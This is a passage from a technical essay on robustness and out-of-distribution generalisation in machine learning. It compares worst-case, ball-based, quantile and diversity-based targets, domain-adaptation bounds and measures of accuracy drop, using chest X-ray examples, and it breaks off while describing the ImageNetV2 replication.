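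The account gives no numerical threshold for a small change and leaves the measurement of robustness to future work. It does offer a logic for deriving new facts from robust classifications, for instance that every robustly classified 8 has two clear circles, even though some borderline 8s do not. But its verdicts depend on regions that a person chose, just as the verdict on the X-ray model depends on D_M, and using a mathematical procedure to fill these blanks doesn't remove the choice.

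### Beyond accuracy

Freiesleben and Grote have two further reasons for preferring robustness to OOD generalisation. One is that robustness applies to any target, while OOD generalisation is only about performance in deployment. This is true, and the wider scope is sometimes useful. For example, methods that explain a prediction by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most can give very different answers after a small change to the image, and the concept of OOD generalisation is little help with this problem. But the wider scope adds nothing for someone who wants to know whether a model works at a new hospital.

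It also means that robustness is not always good. Freiesleben and Grote mention a finding that such highlighted images can stay much the same when the model behind them changes. An explanation that does not depend on the model it should explain is useless, so its robustness is a flaw. We need to know the target and the modifier to tell whether robustness is a merit.

The same model can count as robust under one choice of target and not under another. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that accuracy is a poor measure of robustness because it mixes how a model responds to a shift with how well it does its task. They want a measure that never rises as the shift grows and distinguishes models only by how they respond to the shift. In their view, a classifier that always gives the same answer is "robust by definition".

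Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, whether a model counts as robust can depend on the chosen target. A model that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray is robust if the target is its predictions, because they never change. It may not be robust if the target is its accuracy in use, which depends on how many patients have pneumonia. At the rates in the study by Zech and colleagues, the model would be right for 98.8% of patients in the NIH images, where 1.2% have pneumonia, and 65.8% at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% do, a drop of 33 points.

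Carvalho and colleagues propose a measure called Posterior Agreement, which compares a model's output on a test set with its output on a shifted version of that set. The method turns the model's scores on each version into a probability distribution, then adjusts a shared parameter that controls how sharply peaked both distributions are until they agree as much as possible. This maximum agreement is the robustness score. The method needs no correct labels, so developers can use it where labelled data are scarce. Carvalho and colleagues report that it also separates models more finely than accuracy does. It cannot replace accuracy in a claim about a clinic, because a model's predictions can agree closely across the two versions and still be useless.

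### Is the causal reading needed?

Freiesleben and Grote's other reason is that robustness is inherently causal. They argue that this makes it useful for more than auditing, because causal knowledge lets developers control a model's behaviour and choose ways to improve it.

But OOD generalisation can be causal too. Arjovsky presents the example with two predictors as a problem of OOD generalisation, and each environment in it results from an intervention on β. Freiesleben and Grote themselves say that distribution shifts can always be described as interventions in the mechanism that generates the data. If so, any claim about a distribution shift can be read causally, whether it uses the term "robustness" or "OOD generalisation".

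A claim about accuracy also probably doesn't need an intervention. Once the model and the loss function are fixed, the risk R_Q(f), which is the expected loss under Q, depends only on the distribution Q. It is the same whether someone brought Q about or merely found it, so T | do(M = Q) equals T | M = Q and the do-notation can be dropped.

Freiesleben and Grote anticipate the objection that the relation between the modifier and the target may be purely functional. They answer that models run on physical systems, on which researchers carry out experiments, and that a causal description of a purely functional relation is still possible, although it is like taking a sledgehammer to crack a nut. Neither answer shows that a causal description is necessary in such a case, and with the sledgehammer comparison they nearly concede that it isn't. Where there are causal dependencies beyond the functional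 one, they make the stronger claim that only a causal analysis makes sense.

The portable X-ray machine is such a case. The modifier is the machine, which is only one part of what determines the distribution of images, and which machine a patient gets depends on how ill the patient is. A manager deciding whether to buy portable machines for patients who can stand needs the 88% figure, which comes from an intervention. A ward doctor who wants to know how often the model is right at the bedside needs the observed 75%. The two figures answer different questions, so a claim has to specify whether its modifier is the machine or the whole distribution of images. The causal reading matters only if the modifier is the machine.

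The definition needs more care when a model changes the data it later receives. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model that helps a hospital decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. People who distrust algorithms might then avoid the hospital, so its patients would differ from those in the training data. The intervention do(M = m) sets M to m regardless of what would otherwise determine it, including the model's own influence. A test under this intervention can show how the model performs on a given group of patients, but not which group will come to the hospital after it adopts the model. Two models could have the same accuracy on every group and drive away different patients. To capture this difference, the modifier would have to be the decision to deploy the model, with the change in patients as one of its effects.

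Developers cannot learn from a failed robustness test alone how to improve a model. If the COVID-19 model does badly on images from other X-ray machines, they may know from earlier experiments that varying the background of the training images helps. That knowledge is causal, but its modifier is the training procedure, while the deployment distribution stays fixed. Freiesleben and Grote separate testing robustness from improving it, so a causal claim about the effect of new machines does not include one about the effect of new training methods.

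### What a worst-case verdict leaves out

A robustness claim is true only if the inequality holds throughout the domain. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how uncertain a target is, however large that uncertainty is. Uncertainty quantification considers all possible scenarios and weights them by likelihood, whereas robustness considers only those in the domain and treats them equally, so one outlier can make the claim false.

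Predictor A shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 99% of hospitals have β = 1 and 1% have β = −1. A's average risk is then

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.53,

while B's is 1. On a domain containing both values of β, A fails at a tolerance of 0.4 and B passes, although A's average risk is little more than half of B's. If the user drops β = −1 from the domain as too rare to matter, A passes as well. Choosing a domain can therefore involve a judgement of probability, but a crude one, in which a scenario either counts fully or does not count at all.

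The worst-case verdict has its own advantage, because an average of 0.53 does not help patients at the few hospitals where A's risk is 3.5. Freiesleben and Grote warn that uncertainty estimates can look optimistic when a devastating scenario is unlikely. They also doubt that anyone can assign sensible probabilities to deployment distributions. They recommend uncertainty quantification more for individual predictions, where a doctor can use it to decide when to give the model's output little weight. Arjovsky says that weighting environments by a prior probability "would make perfect sense", but he too expects that people can rarely express what they know as a probability distribution, and that the calculations would often be intractable.

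A yes-or-no verdict also omits the size of a failure. With a tolerance of 0.4, a model whose risk changes by 0.41 and one whose risk changes by 3 both fail. Reporting the smallest tolerance at which the claim would hold shows the difference without requiring probabilities, and readers can compare that number with the tolerance they need. For predictor A, this tolerance is 0.375 when β ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and 3 when the range starts at −1.

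A requirement can also combine worst-case and probabilistic conditions. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, describes classifiers in a logic where each "possible world" is a dataset. One kind of formula expresses that a property holds with a probability in a given range, for example that the classifier fails on at most 5% of a dataset. Another expresses that a formula is true in every dataset reachable by certain changes. Together they can express the requirement that the error rate stay at or below 5% on every permitted variant of the test data. This requirement is probabilistic within each dataset and worst-case across datasets, like a claim about accuracy under Freiesleben and Grote's definition.

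One can also relax the requirement across datasets. Schwarze and colleagues list the mean impact of a perturbation, the maximum impact and the probability of a low impact as measures of robustness. For the X-ray model, one could use the last measure to claim that accuracy falls by no more than 10 points at 95% or more of the hospitals in a region. This is as testable as a claim about all of them, provided someone specifies how to count or sample the hospitals. A regulator might find it sufficient, but a hospital manager would still have to check whether their hospital is among the other 5%.

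## Which target distributions can a claim name, and how wide can they be?

Under the robustness definition, a claim must cover some set of target distributions, which the user chooses. Researchers have described such sets in five main ways, and the table applies each to the X-ray model from the earlier sections. The model's error rate is 8% at its home hospital, 15% at a second hospital and 39% at a third. In each condition, t is the highest risk that still counts as success.

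| Target | Condition | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| One named distribution Q | R_Q(f) ≤ t | Error of at most 15% at the second hospital |
| A family of environments | R_e(f) ≤ t for every e in the family | At most 15% at every hospital in the region |
| A ball around the training distribution P | R_Q(f) ≤ t for every Q with D(P, Q) ≤ r | At most 15% wherever the data are within distance r of the home hospital's |
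| A random environment | Pr[R_e(f) ≤ t] ≥ p | At most 15% at a randomly chosen hospital, with probability 95% |
| All diverse distributions on a domain | R_Q(f) ≤ t for every Q with entropy of at least H(U) − γ | At most 15% on any sufficiently varied collection of chest X-rays |

### One named distribution

A claim about a single distribution Q commits the claimant to nothing about other distributions, but it is the easiest to check, because anyone with enough labelled data from Q can estimate R_Q(f).

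Even naming a single hospital doesn't specify one distribution, because the hospital buys new scanners and sees more pneumonia in winter. A more precise claim would give a population and a date, such as "adults X-rayed at the second hospital in 2025", but a manager deciding whether to buy the model wants to know how it will perform on next year's patients. The claimant must either assume that next year's data will resemble last year's or make a claim about a family of distributions, one for each way the hospital might change.

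### The worst member of a family

Arjovsky measures OOD performance by the worst case over a family ℰ of environments:

R_OOD(f) = max over e in ℰ of R_e(f).

One of his examples is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so the model can do well by recognising the landscape, but it then fails on cows at the beach. The family of target distributions includes mixtures of both animals on beaches or grass in any proportion. A claim about R_OOD must hold for the least favourable mixture, perhaps one where every cow is on a beach, even if that mixture never occurs in practice.

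Arjovsky has doubts about this measure because some environments are harder than others, and the hardest one alone determines its value. Montasser, Shao and Abbe, in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, illustrate the problem with three environments. One predictor has errors of 1%, 1% and 49%, and another has 49% in all three. Both have the same R_OOD, although the first is plainly better. Arjovsky suggests looking for predictors that minimise R_OOD and are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

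Montasser and colleagues also consider regret, which is a model's risk minus the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves in the same environment. If the two predictors above are the only candidates, the first's largest regret is 0 and the second's is 48 points. Regret is a fairer measure when images are too blurred for any model to read. It can be misleading for a clinic, because a model that is wrong 49% of the time has zero regret in any environment where no other candidate does better.

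A claim may also name a family of distributions much larger than the set of training environments. Robust optimisation trains a model by minimising its largest risk over the training environments. Arjovsky shows that, under technical conditions, the same solution can also be reached by minimising some weighted average of the training risks. The method therefore interpolates between the training environments, and in his two-predictor example the resulting model still relies on the unstable input. A low worst-case risk in training is weak evidence for a claim about environments outside the training range.

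Montasser and colleagues define the family of target distributions by transformations, such as rotating or shifting an image. Applying a transformation T to every input from the training distribution P gives a new distribution T(P), and the family is the set of all such T(P). This makes the claim concrete, and developers can generate the target data themselves. But it assumes that a transformation never changes the correct label. Mirroring a chest X-ray does not change whether it shows pneumonia, but it moves the heart to the other side, so the correct label changes if the task is to detect misplaced hearts. Developers also have to know which transformations a new hospital will apply. When they do not, Montasser and colleagues propose choosing a large collection of transformations and looking for a predictor with low error on as many of them as possible. That is a weaker claim than low error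 on all of them, and it has to list the transformations on which the predictor succeeded.

### A ball around the training distribution

In distributionally robust optimisation, the family of target distributions usually consists of every distribution within a distance r of the training distribution. The claimant has to choose a distance measure and the radius r, but doesn't have to list individual targets, such as hospitals.

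Suppose the distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. With r = 0.05, the worst-case distribution in the ball moves 5% of the total probability from images the model gets right to images it gets wrong, so the X-ray model's error rises from 8% to 13%. Any other model that starts at 8% also rises to 13%. The worst-case error is therefore the same for two models that agree on every image from the home hospital but disagree on images from a new scanner.

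Arjovsky reports a general result of this kind by Hu and others. It covers all f-divergences, a class of distances based on the ratio of two probability densities. If the target is an f-divergence ball around the training distribution, ranking classifiers by their worst risk in the ball gives the same order as ranking them by training risk. The ball still provides a valid ceiling, such as the 13% above, but anyone could calculate it from the held-out accuracy.

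The ball may also leave out the hospitals that matter. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is infinite if Q includes images that P could never produce, and a new scanner may produce only such images. The Wasserstein distance stays small when images are altered slightly, so it suits adversarial attacks. But beaches and grass are far apart pixel by pixel, so Arjovsky rejects a small Wasserstein ball for the cow example. A ball large enough to contain both backgrounds would also contain many meaningless images.

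A hospital that wants to rely on such a claim has to compare its own data with the training data to find out whether its data distribution is inside the ball. It cannot tell from unlabelled images whether its doctors label them differently. Instead of fixing r in advance, some researchers look for the smallest shift that makes the model fail.

### A quantile over environments

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, regard the average over environments as too lenient and the worst case as too conservative, since the worst case is unlikely to occur in practice. They assume a probability distribution over environments, which makes the risk R_e(f) a random quantity. A model generalises with risk t at level p if

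Pr[R_e(f) ≤ t] ≥ p,

where e is an environment drawn at random. The smallest t for which this holds is the p-quantile of the model's risk. At p = 0.5 it is the median. At p = 1 it is the worst case, except that it ignores environments with probability zero. If the X-ray model has an error of at most 15% at 19 of a region's 20 hospitals and 39% at the last, and each hospital is equally likely, its risk at level 0.95 is at most 15%, while its worst-case risk is 39%.

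The claim depends on which distribution over environments it names. Eastwood and colleagues mention a distribution over candidate hospitals and a distribution over changes to one hospital's set-up. Drawing hospitals with equal probability also gives a different distribution from drawing them in proportion to their number of patients. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is often unknown, so they work with the model's risks on the training environments. If those environments are self-selected, such as teaching hospitals that volunteer their data, they are a poor guide to the rest. Arjovsky similarly criticises methods that assume training and test environments come from the same source.

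A quantile claim also needs many environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. For example, if a model passes at every randomly chosen hospital where it is tested, the developer needs 59 hospitals to be 95% confident that it would pass at 95% or more of all hospitals. This is because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05.

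With fewer environments, researchers have to make an assumption about the ones they haven't seen. Using only the raw risks from ten hospitals would mean assuming that no other hospital can be worse than the worst of the ten. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the observed risks into a curve whose tail extends beyond the largest. The length of that tail depends on the smoothing method, so the choice of method is an assumption about how bad unseen hospitals can be.

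### All diverse distributions on a domain

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, start from a domain of possible inputs and require a model to do well under every distribution on it that is diverse enough. They measure diversity by entropy, H, which is highest for the uniform distribution U. Their risk measure is

r_dd(f; γ) = max over Q with H(Q) ≥ H(U) − γ of R_Q(f).

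A uniform distribution over a fraction e^(−γ) of the domain is just diverse enough for the claim to cover it. With γ = ln 2 (about 0.69), the claim therefore covers the uniform distribution over any half of the domain, along with many non-uniform distributions. This set of target distributions does not depend on the training distribution, which can be far from all of them.

It is nevertheless another ball, because H(U) − H(Q) equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from U. The claim therefore covers every distribution within γ of the uniform one, which makes the worst case easy to calculate. If a model has an error of 8% under U and γ = ln 2, the least favourable distribution puts about 53% of its probability on inputs that the model gets wrong. If the error under U is e^(−γ) or more, the set includes a distribution made up entirely of such inputs.

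That limit becomes severe when inputs vary in many ways. Suppose that images differ in 20 independent characteristics and that one hospital's images cover only half the range of each. Those images fill about a millionth of the domain. To rule out complete failure at any hospital with so narrow a range of images, the model's error under U would have to be below about one in a million. Loukas and colleagues conclude that robustness to every diverse distribution is a realistic aim only if γ is small.

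Loukas and colleagues' main practical result is that, for a given level of training error, training on uniformly distributed data gives the best guarantee. This holds for every γ, so developers do not have to choose γ before training. They add that the theorem does not account for helpful tendencies of the model or training algorithm, or for errors from limited data. Few developers can sample uniformly, and the researchers suggest that those who cannot give more weight to rare kinds of training example.

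The domain is the hardest part to specify. A uniform distribution over all possible pixel values would consist almost entirely of noise, so someone has to decide what counts as a possible chest X-ray. Loukas and colleagues suggest defining the domain from prior knowledge of the task when data are limited, and as "the set of all natural objects" for foundation models. Even with an agreed domain, a children's clinic might be too specialised to count as diverse, in which case the claim does not cover it.

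### Two rules that fit the same data

A claimant can define any of these sets to be very wide, but whether a model can succeed on a wide set depends on more than its training data, as a simple example from Aaronson and colleagues shows. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The network might have learned the intended rule, x, or it might have learned x ⊕ y, which gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow.

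Both rules are right on every training image and on every held-out image from the same source. If every target image has a yellow corner pixel, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. Nobody seriously expects a network to fail this way, but classical generalisation theory does not exclude it, because the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

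Aaronson and colleagues see this as a modern version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version, something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Goodman argued that the mention of a date makes "grue" more complicated than "green" only in our language. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue until that date and green afterwards. They would need a date to define "green", as grue until 2030 and bleen from then on. In the same way, one could describe images so that x ⊕ y is the simple rule and x the complicated one, and the data would give no reason to prefer either description.

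No-free-lunch theorems generalise this. If N target images lie outside the range of the training data, there are 2^N ways to label them as cats or dogs. A model that gets k of them right under one labelling gets N − k right under the reverse labelling, so its average accuracy over all labellings is exactly 50%, whatever algorithm produced it. Real labels surely aren't a random choice from all possible ones, but that is an assumption about the task, and every claim about inputs beyond the training range needs some assumption like it.

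Even two possible labellings can rule out a guarantee of low target error. Zhao considers two target problems that have identical training data but require different answers on a share μ of the target inputs. A learner that sees only the training data must behave the same way in both problems, so it gets each of those inputs wrong in at least one of them. The two error rates therefore add up to at least μ, and one of them is at least μ/2. For the corner pixel, μ is 1, so no learner can guarantee an error below 50% in both problems.

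### The Ben-David bound and its limits

Domain adaptation is the study of learners that also receive unlabelled data from the target. Its best-known result is a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Let 𝓗 be the set of rules that the learner can choose from. For every rule h in 𝓗,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + d(P, Q) + λ.

How often two rules in 𝓗 give different answers can differ between P and Q. The discrepancy d is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules in 𝓗. The joint error λ is the lowest total of training error and target error that any single rule in 𝓗 achieves, and h* is the rule that achieves it.

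Zhao outlines a proof in three steps. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate of disagreement under Q. That rate is at most the rate of disagreement under P plus d. The two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Since R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) = λ, combining the three inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the training error is 0.08, the discrepancy is 0.05 and the joint error is 0.10, the target error is at most 0.23.

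Unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the discrepancy but not the joint error λ, which depends on the target labels. If two hospitals label the same images differently, no single rule can match both sets of labels, and λ is large even if the hospitals' images are indistinguishable.

*Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation* (2010), by Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál, proves that neither the discrepancy nor the joint error can be ignored in general. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the results. One theorem shows that when the joint error is small but the discrepancy is unrestricted, there are problems on which a learner's error exceeds one half with probability above one half. This is true even under covariate shift, where the relation between input and label stays fixed. The other theorem gives a similar result when the discrepancy is small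 but the joint error is not. Both hold for any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled target examples, so more data of either kind does not help.

The corner pixel example illustrates the first theorem. If 𝓗 contains both x and x ⊕ y, one of them is right on all the data, so λ = 0. But the two rules agree on all the training data and disagree on all the target data, so d = 1. We cannot tell from unlabelled pictures of cats and dogs with yellow pixels which rule is right.

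An invented medical example illustrates the second. Suppose that in both groups, patients with even ages are ill and patients with odd ages are healthy, but every training patient has an even age and every target patient has an odd age. The available rules all have the form "ill if older than c". Any two of these rules disagree on a range of ages that contains about the same share of patients in both groups, so the discrepancy is close to 0. But the best rule in training calls everyone ill, which is wrong for every target patient. The bound allows for this because λ is about 1.

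These theorems show that some problems with a large discrepancy are hopeless, but not that all are, and the bound often can't be used to tell which ones. The rules x and x ⊕ y have the same training error, d and λ, so the bound gives them the same ceiling. One of them has a target error of 1, so the ceiling must be at least 1, which makes it useless for the other rule, whose target error is 0. Aaronson and colleagues think the discrepancy is almost never small in the cases people care about.

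The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues supports them. A network in the study identified almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Any set of rules that includes this network and a rule that always gives the same answer has a discrepancy close to 1 between the two hospitals. Yet the AUC of the model trained at one hospital fell only slightly at the other. Loukas and colleagues also cite an empirical analysis by Vedantam and others, who found the theory of little use for predicting generalisation in practice.

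Many methods try to reduce the discrepancy by learning a representation of the data in which the training and target inputs look alike. Zhao warns that this cannot supply missing labels, and Arjovsky adds that it can destroy useful information. If cows are more common in one environment than in another, a feature that detects cows must have different distributions in the two, so a method that forces the distributions to match has to discard that feature. In the pneumonia study, the disease was much more common at one hospital than at another, so the distribution of any representation that reveals it perfectly must differ between them by at least 33 percentage points.

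Zhao describes a more cautious approach, called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a predictor with low risk or reject the target sample. A developer using such a method would claim that the model works at any hospital whose data the method accepts, rather than at a fixed list of hospitals. That claim would still hold if the method rejected almost every hospital, but the method would then be of little use.

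### Reaching further by assuming more

Two more recent results cover much wider targets by making assumptions about features, the properties of an input that a model uses. Ye, Xie and colleagues, whose work on influence functions is discussed above, published the earlier result in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They ask whether a feature that is stable across the training environments stays stable elsewhere.

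They define the variation V of a feature as the largest difference in its distribution between any two environments, comparing only inputs with the same label. For example, if a measure of lung shadow has almost the same distribution among pneumonia patients at every hospital, and also among healthy patients, its variation is low. They also define informativeness, which measures how well the feature separates the labels. An expansion function s then limits how much the variation can grow. A problem is learnable if there are an s and a threshold δ such that

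V(all environments) ≤ s(V(training environments))

for every feature with an informativeness of at least δ. The function has to be increasing, with s(x) ≥ x, and it has to approach 0 as x does. If s(x) = 3x, a feature that varies by 0.05 across the training hospitals can vary by at most 0.15 across all of them.

Under this assumption, Ye and colleagues bound the difference between a model's worst risk over all environments and its worst risk over the training environments. If the model's last layer is linear, the difference is at most a constant times s(V), where V is now the largest training variation of any combination of the model's features. A second theorem gives problems in which even the best classifier has a difference of at least another constant times s(V), so a tighter proof could not remove the dependence on s.

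Their own counterexample resembles the corner pixel. In every training environment, images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one. In all other environments, the colours are reversed. Colour predicts the label perfectly in training and has a variation of 0, but its variation over all environments is the maximum possible. Since s(0) must be 0, no expansion function can bound that variation, and the problem is unlearnable.

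Ye and colleagues tested whether real problems satisfy the assumption by training thousands of models on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in several styles. They plotted the variation of about 2 million features in the training environments against their variation in all environments. With no threshold on informativeness, some features were almost constant in training but varied a lot elsewhere, so no expansion function could satisfy the assumption. With the threshold δ set to 0.15 or more, they concluded that such a function exists.

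This conclusion rests on a judgement about the shape of a plot. For any finite set of features that all vary at least slightly in training, some curve meets the definition, just as some ε always satisfies Fokoué's. The check also used data from the supposedly unseen environments, which a developer facing a truly new hospital doesn't have. The conclusion does have some indirect support. When Ye and colleagues selected trained models by validation accuracy and low variation together, instead of validation accuracy alone, average OOD accuracy rose on all three benchmarks they tried, by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

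The other result is the sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues, which needs only one training distribution. Suppose that each input has n features and that the true rule f uses at most k of them. The learner picks a rule h that also uses at most k features and fits every training example. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses. If the number of training examples is at least

C × (v + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε)),

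then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has an error of at most ε on every target distribution that matches the training distribution on A. Here v measures how flexible rules on k features can be, and C is a constant. The other features may change in any way at all. Irrelevant features are also cheap, since n enters only through its logarithm.

The proof uses the fact that neither rule depends on anything outside A, so how often they disagree depends only on the distribution of the features in A. If that distribution is the same in training and in the target, so is the rate of disagreement, and by in-distribution theory that rate is below ε. An extended version allows the distributions of the features in A to match only approximately, but requires more training examples.

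In the corner-pixel example, the theorem distinguishes the two rules, which the Ben-David bound could not do. For the learned rule x, the set A contains only "cat or dog", and the target may have pixels of any colour. The total variation distance between training and target is then 1, the largest possible, because no image could come from both. The theorem still guarantees a low error. For x ⊕ y, A also includes the pixel, whose distribution has changed, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With k = 1, the learner could not have chosen x ⊕ y anyway, because it uses two features. The same limit excludes "grue", which depends on the date as well as the stone.

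Goodman's reply applies here too. If the learner's features were the date and "grueness", "grue" would use one feature and "green" would use two. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their account needs features given in advance, and they suggest that experience does come to us this way, for example through separate channels for sight and hearing. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space. This version doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but swapping "green" for "grue" is not a rotation of the axes, so it doesn't answer Goodman either.

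The theorem is hard to apply to images for a related reason. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no small set of pixels determines whether there is one. Arjovsky raises this objection to earlier methods that searched for stable subsets of variables. The features would have to be something like "pointed ears", which a network has to learn, and nobody can inspect the true rule to see which features it uses. So a developer can check at most half the condition, by examining which features the learned rule uses.

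Aaronson and colleagues tested the idea on US census data, using logistic regression to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on Californians and tested on Texans, and varied how strongly the method favoured models with few features. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8%, with about 102 of the 711 available columns in use. It was 77.3% with about 702 columns and 81.7% with 8. On held-out Californians, the 102-column and 702-column models scored 87.5% and 87.6%, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed the difference between them. The models with the most columns also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues present this only as an illustration. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns their joint distribution, and they do not know which features the true rule uses.

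### Why shift distance does not settle the matter

A small enough shift is always safe in one sense. For a loss between 0 and 1, the risk cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of inputs and labels. Beyond that, the two-predictor example already showed that distance is a poor guide to a model's performance. These three cases are more extreme:

| Change in the data | Model relies on | Distance between inputs | Error on the target |
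|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pixel turns yellow | Animal | 1 | 0% |
| Corner pixel turns yellow | Animal and pixel | 1 | 100% |
| Same images, all labels reversed | Animal | 0 | 100% |

The first two cases involve the same shift, and in the third the inputs do not change. Generalisation depends on whether the relation between the features the model uses and the label still holds after the change.

A developer claiming that a model will work at a distant hospital should explain what the model relies on and why that will be the same there. If the new hospital prints its name in a different corner of every image, the distance may be 1, but a model that relies only on the lungs will not be affected, while one that has learned to recognise hospitals by the printed name may fail.

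### Domains chosen for convenience

Researchers may pick a domain because it is easy to work with rather than because it arises in practice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticise much of the work on defences against adversarial attacks for this. That work typically limits the attacker to inputs within a small ball around a given image, which they describe as a toy game that does not correspond to any specific security concern.

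One example from Gilmer and colleagues is an attacker who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that detects copyrighted video. The attacker has no reason to keep the changes invisible, because viewers will put up with a picture that is cropped or filmed from a television screen, and real attackers do both. A detector that resists every tiny change to the pixels could still miss these streams. Gilmer and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of attacker, including those who must keep the content of a given input, those who need only avoid looking suspicious, and those who can submit anything. They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for the sake of security to give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply.

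There are good reasons to test on small balls. Gilmer and colleagues exempt research with other aims, such as improving generalisation or imitating biological vision, and they accept restricted attacks in work on spam filters that justifies the restriction. Failure on a small ball can also refute a larger claim, because a model that fails on invisible changes fails on every domain that includes them, even if no attacker would bother with such changes. But passing on the ball is no evidence about cropped video.

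One can also reply that researchers choose every tractable domain partly for convenience. Eastwood and colleagues say that assumptions about the types of shift are often hard to justify and impossible to test, and their own distribution over environments is usually unknown. If researchers had to wait for a fully realistic domain, they could prove very little. This is a reason to use simple domains in research, but not to draw broader conclusions from them. It may be true and useful that no change of at most ε to a pixel alters a model's answer, but to conclude that the model is secure, researchers need a further argument that attackers will stay within those limits.

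## How large a drop in performance can still count as success?

A claim of out-of-distribution generalisation needs both a target distribution and a limit on how much worse the model may do there. Suppose an X-ray model, A, is 90% accurate on held-out data from its home hospital and 81% accurate at a target hospital. The drop can look mild or alarming, depending on how we measure it.

### Six measures of one result

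If a is in-distribution accuracy and b is accuracy on the target, the absolute drop, a − b, is 9 points. The ratio b/a is 0.90, so the model keeps nine-tenths of its accuracy. The error ratio, (1 − b)/(1 − a), is 1.9, so the model's error rate nearly doubles. All three measures compare the model's results on the target with its own in-distribution results.

Each of the other measures uses a different standard. Regret, as defined earlier, compares A with the best model available for the target. If that model reaches 83%, A's regret is 2 points. Effective robustness compares a model's target accuracy with what is typical for models with the same ID accuracy. If a trend fitted to ordinary models predicts 78% at A's ID accuracy, A's effective robustness is +3 points. An absolute floor requires b to reach a fixed level, such as 80%, regardless of ID accuracy.

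The table adds two more invented models. B is the best available model at both hospitals. The baseline trend predicts a target accuracy of 1.2a − 30, in percentage points.

| Measure | A: 90% to 81% | B: 95% to 83% | C: 70% to 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 9 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Ratio | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Error ratio | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Effective robustness | +3 points | −1 point | +12 points |
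| Regret | 2 points | 0 points | 17 points |
| Floor of 80% | Met | Met | Missed |

The first four measures rank C first and B last, while regret ranks B first and C last. A hospital that chose the model with the smallest drop would buy C and get twice as many wrong diagnoses as with B.

The first four can also give conflicting results. A model that falls from 99% to 97% loses only 2 points but makes three times as many errors. One that falls from 40% to 32% loses 8 points, fewer than A, but keeps a smaller share of its accuracy than A does. One that falls from 70% to 59% loses 11 points, more than A, yet its effective robustness is +5 because the trend predicts 54% for it. Regret and a floor can conflict too. With a floor of 85%, B fails although its regret is zero. At an easier hospital where the best model reaches 99%, a model with 90% accuracy would meet that floor but have a regret of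 9 points.

A floor of 80% allows A to lose 10 points and B to lose 15, but C would have to do 10 points better at the target hospital than at its home hospital. So no single tolerance for the drop can replace the floor for all three models.

### What a raw drop mixes together

A drop can come from a weakness in the model or from a target that is harder for every model. We can separate the two by comparing the model with the best available one at each hospital:

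drop = (best ID accuracy − best target accuracy) + (target regret − ID regret).

A's drop is (95 − 83) + (2 − 5) = 9 points. The best model loses 12 points, and A loses 3 fewer because it trails the best model by 5 points at home but only 2 at the target. C's drop is 12 + (17 − 25) = 4 points, which is small because C already performed poorly at home.

However, the best available model may be far from the best possible one. If every available model relies on the same unstable feature, their shared weakness will look like a harder target in the first bracket. It can be difficult to tell a shared weakness from a harder target even when researchers have tried to make the target no harder than the original, as happened with ImageNetV2.

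### The ImageNetV2 replication

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers have long compared image classifiers on its validation set of 50,000 images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, then asked paid online workers which ones showed a given category. They chose ten images per category so that the selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each image) matched those of the original set.

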